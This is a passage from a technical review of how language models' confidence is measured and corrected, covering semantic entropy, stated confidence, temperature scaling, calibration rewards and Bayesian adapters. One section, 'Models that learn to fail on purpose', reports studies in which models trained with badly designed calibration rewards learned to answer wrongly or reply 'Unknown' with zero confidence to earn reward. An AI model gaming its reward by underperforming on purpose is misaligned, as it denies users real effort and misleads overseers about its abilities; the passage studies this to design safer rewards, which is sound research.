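The probability of a free-text answer depends on its length and wording. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens to remove the effect of length, is a common substitute for the probability of the answer letter used in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compared the two measures on MMLU and on a version of it without answer options. The letter's probability separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers better in more capable models. Perplexity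 was a poor guide to whether free-text answers were correct, and it was no better in more capable models.

### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues turned free-text questions into multiple choice. The model first writes an answer. A new prompt then shows it the question and this answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence, which they call P(True). This method requires one extra pass per answer and also works for long answers, such as computer programs.

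Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples of graded answers improved its calibration and, to a lesser extent, how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The method therefore needs a small set of graded answers to work well.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size had more trouble sorting their own answers into right and wrong than sorting those of smaller models. They suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of what it can tell apart, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Models judged their own answers better when the prompt also listed five answers they had sampled for the same question, for comparison. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for code and worked mathematics.

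### A percentage stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted chat models for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. The evaluator reads the number from the reply, so the method uses only a few extra tokens and needs no access to the model's internals.

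They also asked for several guesses, each with its own probability, and used the guess with the highest probability. The table compares both versions with the agreement among ten sampled answers, measured as the share giving the most common answer. The figures are ECE on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science).

| Model | TriviaQA: sampling | One guess | Four guesses | SciQ: sampling | One guess | Four guesses |
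| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues describe the gaps in their ECE as "(squared)", so it is safer to compare these values within the table than with values from other papers.

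Asking for four guesses reduced the error on SciQ for every model, in most cases by more than half. Tian and colleagues relate this to a psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A simpler reason may also be that dividing the probability among four guesses tends to lower the top guess's probability, which reduces ECE in any overconfident model. This would fit the results on TriviaQA, where the stated figures were already close to the accuracy and extra guesses increased the error for GPT-4 and Claude 1.

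Stated confidence remained poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where the lowest ECE for any model asked for four guesses was 0.198. Calibration also depends on how the model is prompted. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering made no noticeable difference.

Better calibration did not always come with better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by progressively discarding the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. On TriviaQA, Claude 1 scored 0.839 with stated confidence and 0.915 with sampling. This difference may not come from ranking alone, because the score also rises with accuracy and the two methods can select different answers.

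### Agreement among samples

The sampling figures in the table come from asking the model the same question repeatedly, with random variation in its choice of tokens, and grouping the answers by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers that have the most common meaning. If six of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the confidence is 0.6. The method uses only the model's text output, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one and deciding which of them match.

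Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model's true probability of answering Canberra is 0.6, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 0.15. This noise can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model's top answer has a true probability of 0.8 on every question and is right 80% of the time, all ten samples will give that answer on about 11% of questions (own arithmetic). On those questions, the measured confidence is 1.0 but the accuracy is still 0.8. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, so noise was probably not the main cause of its high ECE.

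The result also depends on the sampling settings. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a model that always picks the most likely token gives ten identical answers, so its confidence is always 1. Tian and colleagues used each closed model's default settings, which excluded more of the unlikely tokens for Claude than for the GPT models. This may explain part of the difference between models in the paper's sampling results.

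### Semantic entropy

The largest share does not reflect how the remaining answers are spread. *Semantic entropy* uses the whole distribution of meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) computes it as follows.

1. Sample ten answers to the question. Separately, generate one answer with very little randomness, which is the answer to be judged.
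2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, decides this. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together if the question asks for the capital of France.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, adjusted for length, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the ten answers, which worked about equally well in their tests.
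4. Compute the entropy of these group probabilities, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of group c.

For the ten answers about Australia, counting gives group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms (own arithmetic). The value would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed. Ten different wordings of "Canberra" would also give 2.30 if one counted each wording separately, which is why the grouping matters.

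The 0.90 is a score for ranking questions by how much their answers vary, not the probability that an answer is right. Higher values mean less certainty, and they can exceed 1. The score applies to the whole question, so it is the same whether the answer being judged is Canberra or Melbourne. It also doesn't determine the share of the most common answer. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 and groups of 5, 4 and 1 both have an entropy of 0.94 (own arithmetic), but the largest share is 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

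To convert entropy to a probability of being correct, one has to grade the model's answers to a set of questions and record how often those with an entropy near 0.90 nats are right. If 55% of them are, then 0.90 nats corresponds to a confidence of 0.55 for questions of that kind. Rescaling the entropy to lie between 0 and 1 is not enough, because the result need not match the model's accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues evaluated how well each confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a simple classifier trained on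 the model's internal states.

Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*. If all ten samples name Sydney as Australia's capital, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Training data that repeats a misconception can produce this kind of error. The method can also wrongly flag an answer as unreliable. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gave a launch date as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the method flagged the answer because it put these in separate groups.

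Grouping answers by meaning takes more computation than counting identical ones. Ten answers need between 9 comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ, and each comparison checks both directions (own arithmetic). Longer texts take still more computation because they contain many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

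### A classifier trained on graded answers

With enough graded answers, one can train a classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues trained one that takes only the question as input, so it gives an estimate before the model writes an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They trained the whole model, with an added output for the probability that its answer would be right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

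Kapoor and colleagues gave the classifier the question and the proposed answer, and compared three designs:

- A *probe* is a small network that reads the last layer of the language model, which stays frozen.
- The second design adds LoRA adapters, small pairs of low-rank matrices trained on top of the frozen weights, so that training can change the internal features that the small network reads.
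- The third also uses adapters but asks in words whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the "yes" token.

The tests covered Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but doing so on free-text answers required adapters. The frozen features therefore do not seem to contain enough readily usable information about whether a free-text answer is right.

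Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods, and gains slowed after about 5,000. The full training set had about 20,000, and each training run took one to three days on graphics processors. Training also needed a penalty to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, which lowered the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely changed AUROC. The trained classifier needs one extra pass per answer, which takes much less computation than generating ten samples.

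A classifier of this kind may learn which questions are hard without learning to judge the answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the questions carried information. The resulting classifier did about as well as the probe and clearly worse than the one trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore accounts for only part of the original classifier's performance.

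The classifier doesn't depend much on a model having special access to its own knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at predicting which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right than Llama 2 7B was. Kadavath and colleagues had compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that models had a small advantage in predicting their own success. If Kapoor and colleagues' result holds more widely, an open model could supply confidence figures for a closed one. The classifier still learns from particular kinds of questions, and its calibration can fail on others.

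### How post-training changes calibration

Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning can favour different probabilities. Suppose one answer is right 70% of the time and the only alternative 30% of the time. Log loss, which pre-training minimises, is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7. If reinforcement learning gives one point for each right answer, a model that gives the first answer with probability p has an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1 (own arithmetic). This kind of reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probabilities towards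 certainty even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 (own arithmetic). The adjustment leaves the order of the options unchanged, which suggests that the logits still held much of the information about confidence. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that such an adjustment could not fix.

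OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of RLHF on calibration widely known. Later papers cite it for the finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF than after pre-training alone. Tian and colleagues reproduced this by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. Their table also shows that a chat model's stated percentage can be better calibrated than its answer probabilities, so post-training doesn't affect every confidence figure equally.

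The broadest recent evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled answers from each model, used the share that had the most common meaning as its confidence, and measured calibration with smooth ECE. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on four sets of questions. The models answered in one word, in a sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles.

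Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that pre-training should correct miscalibration that is easy to fix. Suppose that when 70% of a base model's answers to a question share a meaning, that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning would then reduce the model's log loss. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can predict the share before it starts to write. With step-by-step reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with weaker theorems and the experiments.

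Reasoning models fall outside the theory because they work through a problem at length before answering and because developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning. The theory gives no reason to expect agreement among their samples to be calibrated, but it doesn't predict the size or direction of the error.

Papers from 2026 still describe miscalibration after training as normal. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) cites several studies in which models became overconfident after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. It also attributes miscalibration to the scoring of most benchmarks, which give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a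 10% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. Developers could instead reward models during training for expressing their confidence accurately.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), however, found that fine-tuning models that process both images and text improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened. Ye and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to increase uncertainty, which can be consistent with the reports of overconfidence because of how they measured it. They counted the options a model needs to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. Their method uses graded questions to choose the cut-off for including an option, so it reaches 90% whether or not the probabilities are calibrated, and a model can become overconfident and still need more options.

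### Where the studies disagree

Three of the studies reach different conclusions about which method works best.

| Study | Models | Questions | Best calibrated | Best at ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, Llama-2-70B-Chat | Short factual answers | Stated confidence, in most cases | Varies by model |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Sentence-length answers | Not compared | Semantic entropy |
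| Kapoor and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral, 7 to 13 billion parameters | MMLU without options | Trained classifier | Trained classifier |

Results vary most for stated confidence. Kapoor and colleagues found it poorly calibrated even after correction, though fairly good at ranking answers. Their models were much smaller than GPT-4, and their questions came from exams in many subjects. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model explains part of the difference, since stated confidence brought less consistent gains for Llama-2-70B-Chat than for the closed models. All of these models are several generations old, so the figures show that the method can work but not how well it would work with a current model.

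Farquhar and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about sampling, but the choice of models can't explain this because they used some of the same ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that sampling could be well calibrated but ranked answers very poorly. However, they measured how much of the sampled probability agreed with the model's main answer, not entropy over all the meanings. The studies also used different trained classifiers. Semantic entropy beat a logistic regression trained on frozen features with 400 examples per dataset. Kapoor and colleagues also found frozen features inadequate for free-text answers, and their best classifier used adapters and up to 20,000 examples. Neither study compares semantic entropy with a classifier of that kind.

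Sampling agreement is well calibrated in the base models Nakkiran and colleagues tested but poorly calibrated in the chat models Tian and colleagues tested, as expected if post-training harms calibration. It can still rank answers well after post-training: Farquhar and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.790 using only chat and instruction-tuned models.

Some of the differences may come from grading. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade free-text answers and checked it against human graders on five subjects. GPT-3.5's estimates of the answering model's accuracy were off by 0.087 on average, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4. Tian and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to grade SciQ and TruthfulQA, and many of the differences between methods in their results are smaller than 0.087.

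## Ways to correct a language model's confidence

The confidence scores of chat and reasoning models are usually too high. The correction that takes the least compute is to rescale these scores without changing the model. Developers can also reward the model during training for stating its confidence accurately, or average the predictions of several slightly different models.

### Temperature scaling

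*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration in 2017, divides all of a model's logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If z is the list of logits, the new confidence is

q = the largest entry of softmax(z / T).

Suppose a question has two options, with logits of 2 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the logits stay the same and the confidence is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. At T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to e / (e + 1) = 0.73. Temperatures above 1 move the confidence towards an even split between the options, and temperatures below 1 move it towards certainty.

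To find T, the developer needs graded questions that the model did not train on. The model's logits on these questions stay fixed, and a search looks for the T with the lowest log loss. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes the problem as

minimise over T: −Σ_i log softmax(z_i / T)[y_i],

where y_i is the right answer to question i. Suppose every held-out question has logits of 2 and 0, and the model gets 73% of them right. The average log loss is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.58 at T = 2 and 0.61 at T = 4 (own arithmetic). The best temperature is 2, where the confidence equals the accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that a standard solver needs about ten steps, which take a fraction of a second.

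Text generation also divides the logits by a temperature, but does so to control how often the model samples unlikely tokens, which changes the text. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence attached to an answer the model has already chosen.

When a model states its confidence as a percentage in words, there are no logits to adjust, but one can apply the same correction to the odds. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 100% has infinite odds, so it stays at 100% at any temperature (own arithmetic).

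### What one number leaves unchanged

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, and so does the softmax. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change the model's top answer or its accuracy.

Temperature scaling can change the order of confidence across questions, but only when the questions have more than two options. This happens because temperature affects a single strong rival differently from several weak ones. Suppose one question has logits of 1, 0, −10 and −10, and another has 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.73 and 0.80, but at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.54 (own arithmetic). AUROC can therefore rise or fall a little after temperature scaling.

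A single temperature also can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. The model from the earlier example, whose confidence is 0.8 on all history and medicine questions, is underconfident in history and overconfident in medicine, so any temperature that improves calibration in one subject worsens it in the other. No temperature can lower the top answer's confidence below an even split among the possible answers, even on questions where the model does worse than random guessing.

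More flexible corrections include *Platt scaling*, an older method for yes/no classifiers that fits a multiplier and an offset; *vector scaling*, which fits a multiplier and an offset for each class; and *matrix scaling*, which lets every class's logit affect every other's. Guo and colleagues compared them by ECE with 15 bins on image classifiers and a news article classifier.

| Data | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
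| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (100 image classes) | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet (1,000 image classes) | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.022 | failed to converge | 0.045 |
| 20 News (20 article topics) | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.036 |

Matrix scaling did worse than no correction on CIFAR-100, where it had 10,100 numbers to fit (own arithmetic) and only 5,000 held-out images. Vector scaling can fit a different multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Overconfidence in these networks was mostly the same error in all classes, which is why one number could remove so much of it.

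*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant with one temperature per class, chosen to minimise ECE instead of log loss on the held-out data. All of these corrections rely on future questions resembling the held-out ones, so a temperature fitted to trivia questions may be wrong for medical ones.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence q, q does not affect the reward. An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence.

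Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². The average reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

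The term (q − p)² is zero only when the model states the true probability, and the reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model still gets the highest reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets 0.64 if the model states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. An answer with a 50% chance gets at most 0.25 (own arithmetic).

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

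Replacing the Brier score with log loss causes a similar problem, even with the correctness term in place. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average (own arithmetic), while deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence scores zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule is safe only if, at every stated confidence, the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the extra penalty the rule gives a right answer over a wrong one. This extra penalty is never above 1 for the Brier score, but it has no limit for log loss, because the penalty for a right answer keeps growing as the stated confidence approaches zero.

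### Models that learn to fail on purpose

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models exploit unsafe rewards in practice. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on several question sets. One was a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table gives accuracy on the modified set's test questions by difficulty.

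| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Brier score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model whose chance of being right is below 50% scores better by failing on purpose than by trying to answer correctly. With log loss, the threshold is about 65%. Consistent with this, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

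The theory predicts when a model can gain reward by failing, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. The doubled Brier score barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another. A safe reward can also perform poorly for other reasons. On the second set, a model trained with one reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe scored only 0.331 on the easy problems, against 0.531 for a model trained on correctness alone.

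### What calibration rewards achieve

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some of the needed paragraphs missing. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states its confidence. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, and with another language model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. The last two columns show averages over six other tests, from trivia to graduate-level science.

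| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.533 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.539 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a trained judge | 0.630 | 0.07 | 0.539 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.562 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's ECE of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence, and its AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with this. It was therefore a weak baseline for RLCR on HotpotQA, since it had not been trained to state a confidence. The trained judge is a fairer comparison, and RLCR's lead over it is small. However, RLCR needs only one model at inference, while the judge is a second model of the same size.

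Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. When the RLCR model skipped the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The mathematics results were similar. Training on 15,000 problems with RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 when training rewarded only correctness, but the trained judge also reached 0.10. On tests outside mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar tests the model could give high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so that its confidence values added up to more than 1.

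Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, report that calibration learned in one subject can carry over to others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On factual questions, its calibration error matched that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it got far fewer answers right.

### The cost in accuracy

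In theory, RLCR does not reduce accuracy, because its reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. However, the proof describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and six other sets of questions.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
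| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 0.569 | 0.40 | 0.476 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 0.548 | 0.22 | 0.460 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 0.565 | 0.18 | 0.473 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 0.666 | 0.32 | 0.472 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 0.660 | 0.16 | 0.510 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 0.661 | 0.15 | 0.516 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 0.595 | 0.35 | 0.405 | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 0.521 | 0.29 | 0.421 | 0.28 |
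| | RL-ARC | 0.567 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.19 |

In mathematics, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training, by between 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for Llama-8B, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the other questions, RLCR was more accurate for two of the three models.

Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model for a confidence r in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This lowers ECE further, but the expected reward is no longer highest when the model states the true probability. With both multiples set to 1, if an answer is right 80% of the time, the expected reward is highest when the model states 69% (own arithmetic). Part of the improvement may therefore come from a reward that generally favours lower stated confidence, which helps an overconfident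 model but would make a calibrated one underconfident.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. If a model's more confident answers are more often right, training for accuracy makes those answers more frequent and so raises average confidence, whereas calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. Their derivation doesn't account for the rise in accuracy in the same step, so the gap between confidence and accuracy need not widen. It did widen when they trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

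Their remedy rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens of the stated confidence only for calibration. The confidence target also uses the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than a single result. On five mathematics tests, training this way lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training and was 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

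### Averaging over plausible models

Many settings of a model's weights fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples about equally well but give different predictions on new questions. These differences are a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and ordinary fine-tuning discards them by keeping only one setting. *Bayesian* methods instead average the predictions of many plausible settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

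Averaging the predictions of several plausible models usually gives a less confident prediction than a single model does. Suppose a model's logit difference on a two-option question is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Suppose also that the difference varies between plausible models as a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The probability is then 0.50 one standard deviation below the mean, where the difference is 0, and 0.98 one standard deviation above it, where the difference is 4. The drop of 0.38 is larger than the rise of 0.10 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Averaged over the whole curve, the probability is about 0.78 (own arithmetic).

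For this question, averaging has the same effect as a temperature of about 1.6. Another question with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 would keep a confidence of 0.87 (own arithmetic). Averaging can lower the confidence where the plausible models disagree and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere, which a single temperature can't do. However, it only removes overconfidence that the models don't share, so if they all give a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the average is also 0.99.

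Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it when they use the model. *Test-time dropout*, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on, runs each input several times with different units switched off, and averages the probabilities. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several models trained separately, for example with different random seeds. A *checkpoint ensemble* avoids separate training by using several versions of one model saved during a single training run.

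### The Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters

The *Laplace approximation* starts from one trained model and estimates how far its weights could move without fitting the data much worse. It describes the plausible weights by a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is wider where the loss is flatter, because a larger range of weights would fit the data about as well.

A Laplace approximation over all the weights of a large language model is infeasible, because for 7 billion weights the curvature matrix has 7 billion by 7 billion entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies the approximation only to LoRA adapters, which have far fewer weights. A rank-8 adapter for a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix (own arithmetic).

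1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian adapters, classes the method as post hoc because this step needs no changes.
2. Assume that, before any training data, each adapter weight follows a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ.
3. Estimate the curvature F of the loss around the trained weights. The plausible weights then have the covariance matrix Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Even the adapters' 6 million weights are too many for a full matrix, so the method estimates F layer by layer in a compressed form.
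4. For each new question, compute the gradient J of the answer logits, which gives their sensitivity to each adapter weight. The logits' covariance is JᵀΣJ.
5. Draw random logits with this covariance around the model's own logits, apply the softmax to each draw, and average the probabilities.

In an invented example, an adapter has two weights and λ = 1. The loss has a curvature of 99 in the first weight and 0 in the second, so their variances are 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1. Two questions each have a logit difference of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88 before correction. The first question's logit difference depends only on the first weight, which is well determined, with a sensitivity of 5. Its variance is therefore 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, and the confidence falls to 0.87. The second question's logit difference depends only on the second weight, with a sensitivity of 2, so its variance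 is 4 × 1 = 4 and the confidence falls to 0.78.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on common-sense questions with fixed answer options. The table gives ECE after 5,000 training steps.

| Method | WinoGrande, small | WinoGrande, medium | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fine-tuned model | 0.312 | 0.230 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.040 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.150 | 0.041 |
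| Last 3 checkpoints | 0.297 | 0.174 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| 3 separately trained adapters | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.035 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.040 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.021 |

Accuracy was similar for all methods. The single model's log loss on the smaller WinoGrande set was 3.15, although it got 67% of the questions right. WinoGrande questions have two options, so assigning each a probability of 0.5 would have given a log loss of 0.69 (own arithmetic). Three separately trained adapters had a log loss of 2.46, while Laplace-LoRA over all adapters reached 0.60. The separately trained adapters probably helped little because they learned from the same examples and became overconfident on the same questions.

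Temperature scaling came much closer to matching Laplace-LoRA. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and used it to choose the temperature and Laplace-LoRA's λ. Across six tests, the average ECE was 0.180 without correction, 0.064 with temperature scaling and 0.048 with Laplace-LoRA (averages calculated for this report). Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, therefore achieved most of the improvement. It had the lower ECE on one test, ARC-Challenge, but Laplace-LoRA had the lower log loss on all six. Laplace-LoRA has a clearer advantage when graded examples are scarce, because λ can be chosen from the training data alone, as it was for the results in the table.

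Laplace-LoRA captures only the uncertainty that remains in the adapter weights after fine-tuning, because it treats the frozen weights as certain. Its results also depend on the curvature estimate, and a simpler version that ignored correlations between weights did not improve calibration consistently. *BLoB* (2024) learns the spread of the adapter weights during fine-tuning rather than estimating it afterwards, and *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a spread to finished adapters without further training. The same idea extends to the experts in a mixture.

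### Training runs and forward passes

The table shows how much computation each method needs for one answer-letter question, using the settings in the experiments above. RLCR is an exception because its model writes out its reasoning.

| Method | Training runs | Work per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus under a second to fit T | 1 forward pass |
| RLCR | 1 reinforcement-learning run | 1 written answer, 249 tokens on average |
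| Test-time dropout | 1, with dropout on | 10 forward passes |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 1 | 3 forward passes |
| Ensemble | 3 | 3 forward passes |
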